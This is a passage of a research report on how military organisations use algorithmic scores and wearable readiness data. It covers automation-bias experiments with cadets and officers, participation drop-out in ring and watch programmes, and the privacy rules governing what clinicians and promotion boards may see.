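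Nieczypor considers the dispute with Syrskyi a pretext and thinks money mattered more. Fedorov had limited the General Staff's role in buying drones to setting technical specifications, and he planned to do the same for other weapons. Companies that had relied on informal contacts to sell overpriced or poor products stood to lose, and they lobbied for his removal. Fedorov was also a potential rival to President Zelensky. In a June poll, 50% of respondents said they trusted Fedorov, a higher share than for Zelensky. His dismissal is therefore weak evidence about whether the brigade audit was right.

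Both Fedorov and Syrskyi ultimately lost their posts. Protests in support of Fedorov began on 16 July and grew to include calls for Syrskyi's removal. Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi on 21 July and appointed General Mykhailo Drapatyi, who had sided with Fedorov, according to OSW's *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2026). The army was divided. The commanders of the Air Force and the Territorial Defence Forces had publicly backed Syrskyi, and Il Foglio's *Ukraine is changing* (2026) reports that many soldiers urged civilians not to humiliate him. Yevhenii Khmara, the acting minister, permanently replaced Fedorov in August.

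### The systems after Fedorov

On 29 July, eight days after Drapatyi's appointment, the General Staff announced its own audit. The Kyiv Independent reports that it will examine how fully brigades, regiments and corps are staffed and how effectively the army distributes people among them. Fedorov's audit looked for the causes of poor results in the brigades' own leadership, whereas this one also examines decisions made above them. That should help show whether a brigade's poor results come from its leadership or its staffing, since a brigade with half its infantry cannot fairly be compared with a full one. This is at least the third such review in a year, after Fedorov's and a review of personnel distribution that a presidential adviser, Pavlo Palisa, led in November 2025. The announcement, as reported, contains no plan to merge weak brigades.

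The points scheme has kept growing. In August, Brave1 Market began letting units order drones built for a particular task and choose the camera, radio link and payload, according to Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market*. In November, the National Guard's commander was still describing points as a way to link a unit's results to its future supplies. The ranking therefore helps determine which units get equipment, but Ukraine has no published method for adjusting it for the sector in which a unit fights.

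## Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

Officials often defend scores and rankings by saying that a human makes the final decision, but this protects a soldier only if the human notices when the software is wrong. How often people notice is hard to measure in real units, because often nobody knows for certain which decision was right. Experimenters can establish the right answer beforehand, make some of the advice wrong at random, and count how often people follow it.

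People can make three kinds of error with algorithmic advice. They may follow wrong advice (an error of commission), reject correct advice, or fail to look for something the system never showed them (an error of omission), such as the file of a good officer whom the software screened out. Researchers count errors of commission and omission as automation bias.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

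Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they saw advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

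They also measured how much participants knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. People in the middle of each scale changed their answers most often on an algorithm's advice.

| Measure of AI background | Changed answer at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
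| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people over-rely on it, while more knowledge makes them careful. The table only partly supports this, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The evidence about people with more knowledge is also limited, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

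A further analysis, of participants who had done badly in practice, is more persuasive. It measures how often their changes of mind replaced a wrong answer with a right one rather than the reverse. Only about 50% of the changes were for the better among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

### Are two judges better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. If results are roughly bell-shaped, the average combined result would be at about the 41st percentile of the results from whichever did better alone.

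People and AI together tended to do best when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. When the AI was more accurate, people tended to make the result worse, presumably by overruling it when it was right. As a military example, Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

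Whether a human reviewer helps depends partly on whether the reviewer or the algorithm is more accurate, and for many personnel decisions nobody knows. AutoCSL's close match with past reviewers, for example, doesn't show whether it or a board is better at picking commanders.

### Cadets and officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When an algorithm gave wrong advice that participants could have checked, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

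Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and many were not American. Cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is little better than guessing. A statistical adjustment may not fully correct for a difference that large.

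The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates their resistance to it. The cadet figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easy rounds in which cadets received any algorithmic advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change.

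In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to their decisions.

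The cadets made enough mistakes that the labels could have helped them. In one set of clear films, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only 29% when the stranger held a camera, according to estimates calculated from the published model. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The study was also small, and in another set of films the margin of error was so wide that correct labels could have tripled the odds of a right decision without the researchers detecting it.

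The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but calls for caution because this is a single study.

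These results need cautious interpretation because they show how often people approved strikes, not how often they were right to. If participants approved 70% of bad recommendations from human analysts and 60% of bad ones from software, they would appear averse to the software while still following it far too often.

### When people cannot check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants sorted ambiguous images into enemies and civilians and then decided whether to fire a missile. A robot adviser agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their answer, and their accuracy fell substantially.

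In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh an attack against the risk to civilians. Both an aggressive and a cautious AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice from a familiar partner. For three months, 62 American cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets moved towards it (49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human). When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. No group faced the dilemma repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might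 have changed their minds anyway.

The most likely reason the results conflict is that people rely on advice when they cannot check it. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could look at the stranger's hands. People judging the ambiguous images had no such check, and the dilemma had no agreed right answer. If this explanation is correct, it is a concern for promotion boards, which would tend to rely on advice because they cannot tell from a file whether an officer will command well.

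*No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of how recruiters misjudge their own control, supports the same conclusion. Its 528 participants chose among candidates of similar quality. Without AI, they chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When software favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor. The participants were not trained board members, but many evidently adopted a bias that a human reviewer is supposed to catch.

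### What the screen leaves out

Even a reviewer who handled every recommendation perfectly could not recover candidates that the software had already screened out. Suppose software cuts a list of 1,000 officers to 300, and the 300 include 80 of the 100 who would make the best commanders. A board that reads the 300 files and makes no mistakes will still miss the other 20. Similarly, a commander can overlook a sick soldier because of a green readiness score, but the sergeant still sees that soldier in person.

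Experiments provide the least evidence about errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice. Some of the evidence comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 finding by Mosier and colleagues that experienced pilots made more of these errors than inexperienced ones, so a board of senior officers may be no less prone to them than a board of junior officers.

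*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study at Denmark's largest recruitment agency, Jobindex, suggests how to examine omissions outside the laboratory. Recruiters there can assess a list of people that software recommends, then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for others. The researchers analysed the two steps separately, which makes it possible to see whether the search makes up for what the list left out. But recruiters decide whether to use the list for each job partly by how hard the job looks to fill, so comparing jobs with and without the list would be unfair.

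A selection board could copy the second step by searching the rejected files before it sees the software's list. The Army's branches were able to add officers to AutoCSL's list, but this helped only officers whom someone remembered.

### Which remedies have worked?

**Explanations** are the most popular remedy, and the evidence for them is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap in trust between software and human analysts. The researchers also report that explanations made people evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. But trusting the software more, relative to the analysts, doesn't mean that people got better at telling good targets from bad ones.

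*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In studies that gave participants explanations but no feedback on whether they had been right, the human and AI together did markedly worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better in studies that gave both. The studies differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Still, it makes sense that people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to trust.

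Leaders often lack that feedback. A medic who pulls a soldier off a march because of a heat alert can check the soldier's temperature at once, but a board that selects officers for command may wait years to find out how they performed, and it never finds out how those it rejected would have done. Showing the board that a phrase raised an officer's score explains the score, but it is not evidence that the phrase predicts good command.

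**Displaying uncertainty** has less evidence behind it than its appeal suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing the AI's confidence. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and the researchers take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to it could not make the cadets more accurate. The result suggests that officers will respond to a supplier's claims about testing, which helps only if the claims are true.

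**Deciding before seeing the score** is a sensible precaution, but most of these experiments can't show how much it helps. Participants answered before seeing the advice in the two aircraft studies, the missile task, the dilemma with the robot assistant and the image-sorting study described below, which lets researchers see what the advice changed. In the Australian study, the labels were already on the film while the cadets decided. These studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of answering first. A leader who sees a red rating on a dashboard before forming an opinion may follow the software more often than people who answer first. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, calls for experiments that randomly vary how recruiters see the advice and include a group that judges without it.

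**Training on failures** addresses overreliance on software, which gets worse as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, repeats the related argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Someone who checks 20 outputs from a system that is right 97% of the time has a 54% chance of finding no mistakes. Instructors could plant errors so that leaders practise catching them. None of the military experiments above randomly assigned anyone to such training, so its effect on officers is unknown. It could also make leaders trust the software too little, since people who see an algorithm make one bad mistake sometimes stop using it.

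**Personal accountability** can improve or worsen people's use of algorithmic advice. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes remote workers who sorted images with help from an AI that was right 85% of the time. They followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their accuracy fell. They feared that relying on it would make them look unsure of their own judgement. An officer whose superiors admire decisiveness may have the same fear.

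### Hiding behind the score or ignoring it

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, warns that AI could become "a shield against personal accountability", because a commander who followed its advice could say they had used the most advanced tool available.

Two experiments give some support to the psychology behind this. The cadets in the drone task felt less responsible for their decisions when either AI advised them. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money with someone else could involve an AI in the decision, and those who did gave the other person significantly less. But because they chose to involve it, they may have differed from the others to begin with. Neither experiment tested whether a superior would accept the software as an excuse, which is what would make it a useful shield.

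The opposing worry is that experienced leaders trust their instincts and ignore data they dislike. The most relevant evidence comes from civilian hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises a study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms where managers could overrule the results of a job test. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions, the people they hired did worse on average. If the managers had mostly been using good private information, their hires should have done better. The study was not a randomised experiment, and managers who often overruled the test may have had harder jobs to fill.

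The same person can rely too much on algorithmic advice in one case and too little in another. A commander may follow a red score about a soldier they hardly know, because that is the safe choice, and dismiss one about a favourite. Kahn and colleagues argue that over-reliance and aversion may need separate remedies, because reducing one doesn't automatically reduce the other. A policy that encourages more overrides would make a score less useful as protection from blame, but it would also give a stubborn commander more room to be wrong.

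### The commander who knows the soldier

Participants in these experiments usually judged strangers, aircraft or invented cases. But a company commander may have information about people in the unit that the software lacks, such as that a soldier is sleeping poorly because of a new baby, or that an officer's weak evaluation came from a supervisor who disliked them.

A study of radiologists comes closest to this situation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient that the AI lacked, or both. On average, the extra information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not. This supports letting a commander who knows relevant facts depart from a score.

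The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen for themselves. A commander could easily make both mistakes. Suppose a sergeant thinks there is a 20% chance that a soldier is injured, then notices a limp that is four times as common among injured soldiers as among healthy ones. The chance rises to 50%. If a red score then appears and the sergeant treats it as equally strong new evidence, his estimate rises to 80%. But if the score is red only because the limp made the soldier move less, it adds no information and the chance is still 50%. A board that reads an officer's evaluations and then sees an algorithm's score based on the same evaluations can also count the same evidence twice.

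Laboratory tasks show that people can mishandle advice even when they are trying to be accurate, and such tasks can also isolate the effect of one feature, such as a label or an explanation. They can't show how often a particular commander's private knowledge is correct, or how much of it reflects friendship or dislike. Cadets have never had to live with the consequences of a bad assignment, and a 12-minute survey does not reproduce the exhaustion of a week without sleep. Hay therefore wants the Army to test leaders with AI at its combat training centres, including when they are tired.

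In one such test, platoon sergeants could predict which soldiers will drop out of a long march, both in their own platoon and in one they don't know. A random half of the sergeants would then see readiness scores, and all of them could revise their predictions. If the sergeants predict better than the scores for their own soldiers but not for strangers, knowing the soldiers improves their predictions. If seeing the scores makes their predictions worse, they should decide without the scores. Medics would still need to watch every soldier on the march, including those nobody expected to drop out.

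## What service members and leaders report

A readiness score depends on the soldier wearing the device, syncing it and answering any daily questions honestly. In several programmes, many people who signed up soon stopped taking part, and surveys suggest that others would withhold information they thought could hurt them.

### How many people keep going

In August 2020 a battalion of the 10th Mountain Division received its MASTR-E rings, wristbands and watches. The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Rowe, told Army Times that 600 soldiers had volunteered. About a year later, after a deployment to Afghanistan, about 100 were still syncing their data and answering the questions regularly.

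The Navy had a similar problem at sea. *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value* (Markwald, Roma and colleagues) describes a project with 1,362 sailors who had Oura rings on nine destroyers, during deployments of 5 to 11 months in 2024 and 2025. Only 27% of the sailors provided data for more than three quarters of the available nights, and 34% provided data for less than a quarter. If every sailor had about the same number of available nights, the researchers received between 30% and 65% of the possible data.

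Low participation may reflect practical problems rather than objections to being measured. The sailors' most common reason for not wearing the ring was safety, presumably because a ring can catch on machinery. Some sailors lost their rings or left them ashore, and some batteries failed. The researchers also received data only if sailors opened an app on their own phones while connected to the ship's satellite internet.

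Most Space Force members joined its wearable studies, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that volunteers for the first study were exempt from fitness tests for two years. Those who stayed out had to resume annual tests, according to Air Force Times. Most members had felt anxious before the old tests, so many may have joined to avoid testing rather than because they wanted to wear a tracking watch.

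### How drop-out biases a unit's score

If the people who stop differ from those who continue, the unit's average will be wrong by this amount:

Error = share of people missing × (average of users − average of non-users)

Suppose a battalion of 600 has a true average readiness score of 60. The 100 soldiers who keep wearing their devices average 70, and the other 500 average 58. The dashboard shows 70, ten points too high. If all 600 wore the devices in the first month, the commander would see readiness climb from 60 to 70 over the year even though no soldier's score had changed.

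Rowe said that soldiers who opted in were performing better, and that he had noticed better decisions under stress. He may be right, but soldiers who felt they were improving also had more reason to continue. The opposite bias is possible if fit soldiers get bored and quit while those who sleep badly keep checking their scores. Comparing the first-month scores of soldiers who stayed and soldiers who left would show whether the groups differed from the start, but not whether some left because they were getting worse.

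Missing nights also distort individual averages. A sailor who sleeps seven hours on four nights and four hours on the other three averages 5.7 hours. If the sailor forgets to wear the ring after long watches on the three short nights, the app shows an average of seven. Markwald and colleagues report that some summaries for commanders had gaps because the ship had no connection. If the connection tended to fail during the most demanding periods, the summaries would have missed the worst sleep.

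A programme can also create the bias by removing people. According to Air Force Times, the Space Force could ask Guardians to leave the first study if they weren't following its terms. Suppose 850 of 1,000 participants meet an exercise goal and the researchers remove 100 of the other 150. The success rate rises from 85% to 94% without anyone exercising more. Researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who enrolled, including those who left.

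### The H2F Management System and data fatigue

The U.S. Army's *Army Expands Program that Transforms How Soldiers Prepare for Combat* calls the H2F Management System the software backbone of Holistic Health and Fitness (H2F). The system gives data to soldiers, their leaders and the dietitians, athletic trainers and other specialists who work with them. Seck described data fatigue during the September 2026 "pre-piloting." The worry is that so much information could overwhelm soldiers and commanders instead of motivating them.

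An earlier pilot shows that few soldiers might use such a system. In 2022 and 2023 the Army tried three commercial platforms in turn at three units, for eight weeks each. Dawidowicz, Repanshek and Timm describe one platform's trial in a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division in *Designing Human Performance Tools for US Army H2F Technology Enablement*. Dawidowicz and Repanshek worked for the companies behind the platform, and Timm worked for the brigade.

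Of the 4,500 paratroopers on the brigade's roster, 1,310 (29%) registered. 543 of them reported sleep data and 128 tracked meals. The presentation gives 10,759 logins in total and an average of 2.8 per week. These figures are consistent if the average covers only soldiers who logged in during a given week, which would mean about 480 active users in a typical week, or 11% of the roster.

These programmes differed in who could see what:

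| Programme | Who saw individual data | What commanders saw or were meant to see |
|---|---|---|
| H2F pilot, 82nd Airborne | Specialists, including dietitians who could see daily meals | A dashboard of their unit's health, performance and progress in fitness and care |
| Navy destroyers | The research team | A sleep summary every two weeks, without names |
| MASTR-E, 10th Mountain | At least one programme specialist | Unit figures, without names |

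MASTR-E did not keep names and numbers completely separate. Commanders sent the soldiers with raised heart rates, described earlier, to medical. In Afghanistan, leaders also checked on a soldier whose sleep was repeatedly interrupted. The soldier later disclosed suicidal thoughts and got help at home. Army Times does not explain how the leaders learned whose readings these were. The case is a strong argument for letting somebody see individual data, but soldiers who had heard "no names" might reasonably have expected their commanders not to learn which readings were theirs.

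The destroyer captains had used the sleep summaries to introduce quiet hours, move drills and meetings, and add rest periods. They also asked for data on sleep times, activity, heart rate and stress, preferably in real time. One wanted the data to include names, so that he could change the watch schedule if the ship's best helmsman had slept badly before a difficult manoeuvre.

The captains also said the summaries confirmed their intuitions about which departments were struggling. People remember agreement more easily than disagreement, so this doesn't establish how often the data contradicted those intuitions. If the data never contradicted them, the captains learned little from the summaries, although one said the figures helped make the case for changing schedules.

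The Army's worry may still be justified, even though the captains wanted data. They received one summary every two weeks about one subject, while H2F covers physical fitness, nutrition, sleep, and mental and spiritual health. If a dashboard tracked ten measures and each wrongly flagged 5% of healthy soldiers on a given morning, about 40% of healthy soldiers would have at least one flag, assuming the errors were independent. In a healthy company of 120, leaders would have about 48 people to check that morning, compared with six for a single measure.

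Weimer, the incoming Sergeant Major of the Army, the service's most senior enlisted position, told Defense One (2023) that he wanted the Army to be deliberate about using such data to assess readiness. He mentioned a sleep doctor who discounted readings from wearable trackers. The possibility that readings may be inaccurate is a separate reason for caution, because showing fewer numbers does not make them more accurate.

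### Who should see the data

Surveys about whether people like a device reveal little about whether they would let a commander see its readings. In *Intensive, Real-Time Data Collection of Psychological and Physiological Stress*, researchers tried several sensors during a 96-hour field exercise at a military college. Of the 20 participants who finished, 12 answered a survey. All 12 said they would wear the Oura ring and a heart monitor again, although they agreed that the heart monitor disturbed their sleep. Five of the 12 had used only one device, so some apparently gave opinions on a device they had not worn.

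The wording of a question also affects the answers. *The ethical dimension of personal health monitoring in the armed forces*, a review of earlier research, summarises a study in which people worried more about their group's privacy when the researchers drew attention to threats to it.

RAND asked in more detail about who sees health information, though its survey was about mental health care rather than wearables. *Perceptions of Mental Health Confidentiality Policies and Practices in the U.S. Military* (Wong, Waymouth and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which was emailed to more than 60,000 active-duty personnel in 2022 and received 1,873 usable responses. Nearly 90% of respondents said privacy concerns would lead them to limit what they told military mental health providers. About 57% agreed that possible harm to their career might affect their decision to seek treatment, and 53%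 would delay or avoid treatment for depression for that reason.

The response rate was 2.8%, so these percentages cannot be applied to the whole force. The true share who would limit what they say could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 99.7%, depending on how nonrespondents would have answered. Wong and colleagues think that people with mental health symptoms or past treatment were more likely to respond. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the average soldier, but it is still useful because these are the people it is most important to reach with a wellness questionnaire. Concern was greatest among respondents with untreated needs.

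Most of the volunteer firefighters studied in *Vaccination gaps in decentralized emergency response* were willing to have medical monitoring, but they wanted it to be voluntary, confidential and separate from decisions about who could deploy. The armed forces would find the last condition hard to meet, because military readiness tools usually exist to inform deployment decisions.

None of these surveys covered service members' views of algorithms that score their files for promotion. The closest evidence is that 55% of RAND's respondents worried that promotion boards would see information about their mental health treatment. This suggests that many doubt that their medical and career records are kept separate, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer a human board to software.

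### Can a soldier refuse?

*Personal health monitoring in the armed forces* (Bovens, van Baarle and Molewijk, 2023) studied a Dutch reserve unit that tested an app called Radar during the COVID-19 pandemic. The app asked users about their symptoms every day and told them either to report for duty or to isolate and contact a military doctor. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, and 78 of the unit's 143 members took part.

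The researchers interviewed four users and eight other people involved with the app. The users talked more about trusting their commander than about weighing risks. One said that when a superior asks for something, "often we simply comply". Another said that joining the military meant temporarily donating body and mind, and that this was not a commercially free choice. Some said they would give up more privacy on deployment than in peacetime.

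Four users are too few to represent the Dutch forces, and the study included nobody who had declined the app. But the interviews show how a person can agree to use it without feeling coerced and without really deciding. Bovens and colleagues note that several scholars doubt whether informed consent is possible in the armed forces, because soldiers learn to put the group's needs before their own.

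Researchers can reduce the pressure by keeping superiors out of the room. *Toward promoting performance nutrition behaviors among tactical athletes* describes inviting 48 Australian infantry trainees to join a nutrition study with no senior soldiers present, and 17 agreed. The study required much more effort than using an app, so its lower rate does not prove that the Dutch reservists felt pressured. The method is harder to apply to wearables because a commander may not know who filled in a form, but can see who refused a ring when nearly everyone else in the platoon wears one.

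Dawidowicz and colleagues' presentation on the 82nd Airborne pilot includes a diagram of how to get soldiers to comply, which lists the commander's role as "Mandate". Soldiers missed 27% of their scheduled appointments, and the planned improvements included a report of missed appointments by unit so that leaders could hold people accountable. But Dawidowicz and colleagues attribute the missed appointments to field rotations, jumps and last-minute guard duty. A commander who used the report to discipline soldiers could therefore blame them for absences that the unit's own schedule caused.

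People dropping out may be the best sign that they were free to refuse. Roughly 500 MASTR-E volunteers gradually stopped taking part, which damaged the data, but they apparently did not feel obliged to continue. A programme in which everyone takes part throughout would need to show that its members could have left.

### Removing, lending and strategic answers

Taking off the device is the simplest way to avoid a bad reading, and a missing night looks the same whether a sailor was hiding a hangover or had a flat battery. One of the Dutch interviewees expected that soldiers who really objected to Radar would not use it even under orders. Bovens and colleagues warn that people who distrust a system may also manipulate it, which could lead commanders to base operational decisions on wrong data.

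Answers to wellness questions are easier to manipulate than pulse readings. If a readiness score is the average of a sensor score and a questionnaire score, and both would be 50 when the soldier answers honestly, a soldier who wants to stay on a course can raise the total to 70 by raising the questionnaire score to 90. A soldier who wants a day off can lower the total to 30 by lowering the questionnaire score to 10. RAND's respondents only said what they would do, but earlier sections gave two signs that people do act this way. Some Guardians deliberately dehydrated themselves before fitness tests, and researchers suspected Marine officer candidates of hiding old injuries.

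The evidence that people lend their devices is much weaker, and none of the studies above reports a confirmed case. A Guardian short of the monthly exercise target could give the watch to a friend who runs, and the friend's minutes would look like the Guardian's own. An unexplained change in someone's usual heart rate could be a reason to ask whether someone else wore the watch, but illness or better fitness can change it too.

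Soldiers have more reason to cheat when a score determines something they care about. In MASTR-E they gained little from a good score, and most simply lost interest. But Rowe hoped that commanders would one day use the data to help decide who serves as a squad's automatic weapon gunner. Soldiers would then have a reason to report sleeping well if they wanted that job, or badly if they didn't.

### Does explaining the purpose help?

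The Stryker team found that soldiers accepted rings when leaders explained the rings' purpose. The Dutch users said that clear communication from superiors affected their trust. On the destroyers, leaders published group results for all sailors and brought them up at musters about twice a week. A third of the sailors still provided very little data, partly for practical reasons that explanations would not resolve.

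Explaining the rules could correct some mistaken fears. In RAND's survey, 56% of respondents wrongly believed that a provider must notify the commander if a service member misses a mental health appointment, and 23% wrongly believed that the provider must do so if a service member receives any mental health care. The U.S. Naval Institute warns that sailors and Marines may be wary of how the military will use their wearable data. Markwald and colleagues recommend assuring sailors that nobody will use the data to punish them.

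Leaders can give such assurances only if they are true. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its 2023 report that data is exceptionally hard to anonymize and that people have often restored the identities removed from it. In the Space Force study, the researchers worked with coded data, but Stars and Stripes reports that health and fitness teams could see how each participant exercised, and that the teams approached participants who had not asked for help. Myers lists supervisors' access to the data among the risks of putting the system into use.

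No study described here compared units that received an explanation with units that did not. Leaders who explain may already have their soldiers' trust, which would raise participation anyway. The Army could test this by randomly choosing some companies for a briefing on who sees which data and what they may do with them. It should count the nights of data soldiers provide six months later rather than the number who volunteer on the first day. An honest briefing might lower participation, because some soldiers would decline once they learned that a specialist could give their name to the commander.

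## Rules, audits and responsibility for the decision

In the American forces, whether a specialist may give a soldier's name to the commander depends mainly on where the specialist works and why the commander wants to know. Military clinics must follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law, which has an exception for commanders. Health.mil's *Military Command Exception* lists purposes that qualify, including deciding whether someone is fit for duty or for a particular assignment. It also lists "other activities necessary for the military mission", which could cover most of what a readiness programme does.

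### What a clinic may tell a commander

The exception allows clinicians to share information but doesn't require them to. The U.S. Army's *The Military Command Exception to the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* adds that they should share only the minimum necessary, and that commanders have no direct access to a soldier's electronic medical record. According to TRICARE, the military health programme, clinics must record these disclosures, but not what soldiers tell a commander themselves. No clinic keeps a record, for example, when a sergeant asks to see the readiness app on a soldier's phone and the soldier agrees.

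The rules for mental health care are stricter. *DoD Instruction 6490.08* (2023) bars clinicians from telling a commander that someone has voluntarily sought care unless the person agrees or one of nine circumstances applies. These include a serious risk of harm to the person, to others or to a specific mission; a stay in a psychiatric hospital; and an acute condition that impairs the person's work. The ninth covers any other case in which an official at colonel level or above decides that the mission outweighs privacy.

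A high score from a suicide-risk model is not one of the nine circumstances. The clinician has to believe the risk is serious, and the score alone can hardly justify that belief when only about one in 1,350 flagged soldiers is a true case. But the instruction also advises clinicians to notify the commander if a patient needs an individual safety plan. A clinician who writes such a plan as a precaution after a false alarm may therefore end up reporting the patient.

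The "minimum" information generally includes the diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and any recommended duty restrictions. A commander who only needs to know that a soldier shouldn't drive at night for two weeks could therefore learn much more.

A commander worried by a score can also order a mental health evaluation, after which the clinician must notify the commander. The Department of Defense forbids ordering an evaluation as a reprisal for a lawful complaint, but that rule doesn't protect a soldier whose commander sincerely trusts an inaccurate score.

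The military departments and the Defense Health Agency must review compliance at least every two years. Using a reporting template, they give the percentage of sampled records that include the date of a notification to a commander and the percentage that include the circumstance that justified it. A clinic could score 100% on both and still tell commanders too much, because neither percentage shows whether the notification was necessary.

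### Data outside the clinic

HIPAA stops applying to health information once a commander has it, but the Privacy Act of 1974 still applies. Many readings never pass through a clinic. HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so it may not cover readings from a smart ring that a unit's fitness coach hands out. The same resting heart rate could come under HIPAA in a doctor's notes, under the Privacy Act in a battalion database, and mainly under the manufacturer's terms if it came from a watch the soldier bought privately.

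The Privacy Act covers records that an agency looks up by a person's name or number. The agency must publish a notice describing the records and their uses. It must also keep the records accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to make fair decisions about people. People can generally see their own records and ask for corrections, though the services may withhold promotion material that would identify a confidential source.

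The act is weaker at stopping new uses. Staff anywhere in the department can see a record if they need it for their duties, and the agency can add uses by publishing a new notice. This is a practical concern because the Pentagon demanded performance data from all the services in 2026, as Army Times reported. Soldiers may have agreed to wear a ring so that a coach could improve their training, and officials running a department-wide programme could later ask for the same readings to compare units.

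Data can also leak. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes, and two months later people noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases. *Pentagon still failing to secure health records of top officials, audit finds* (Peck, 2026) reports that the department's inspector general found it was still not safeguarding the electronic health records of top government officials. The audit did not concern wearables, but soldiers could reasonably ask whether the department protects their records any better. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that some scientists worry AI may become able to monitor a service member's mental state before the forces learn to protect such data.

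A leak harms the unit as well as the soldier. Gelder and colleagues, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, point out that harmless personnel details can become sensitive when combined because they then describe readiness. A month of a battalion's sleep data could show an enemy when the guards are most tired, even though a record of one soldier's bad night would be of little use.

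### What the law requires of promotion boards

Congress regulates officer promotion much more closely than readiness scores. According to MyBaseGuide, the Air Force cannot redesign its promotion boards at will, because Title 10 of the US Code determines how they convene, which records members may consider, what oath they take and how they keep proceedings confidential. Gelder and colleagues write that only the service secretary may address a board in person on matters of substance. Any other substantive communication must reach every member in writing and go into the board's record.

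Since 2013, Pentagon policy has allowed boards to consider "automated computer summaries" of an officer's record. Gelder and colleagues think people could dispute what the phrase covers. It might cover only summaries that condense what is in the file, or also those that compare the officer with earlier officers and predict who will succeed.

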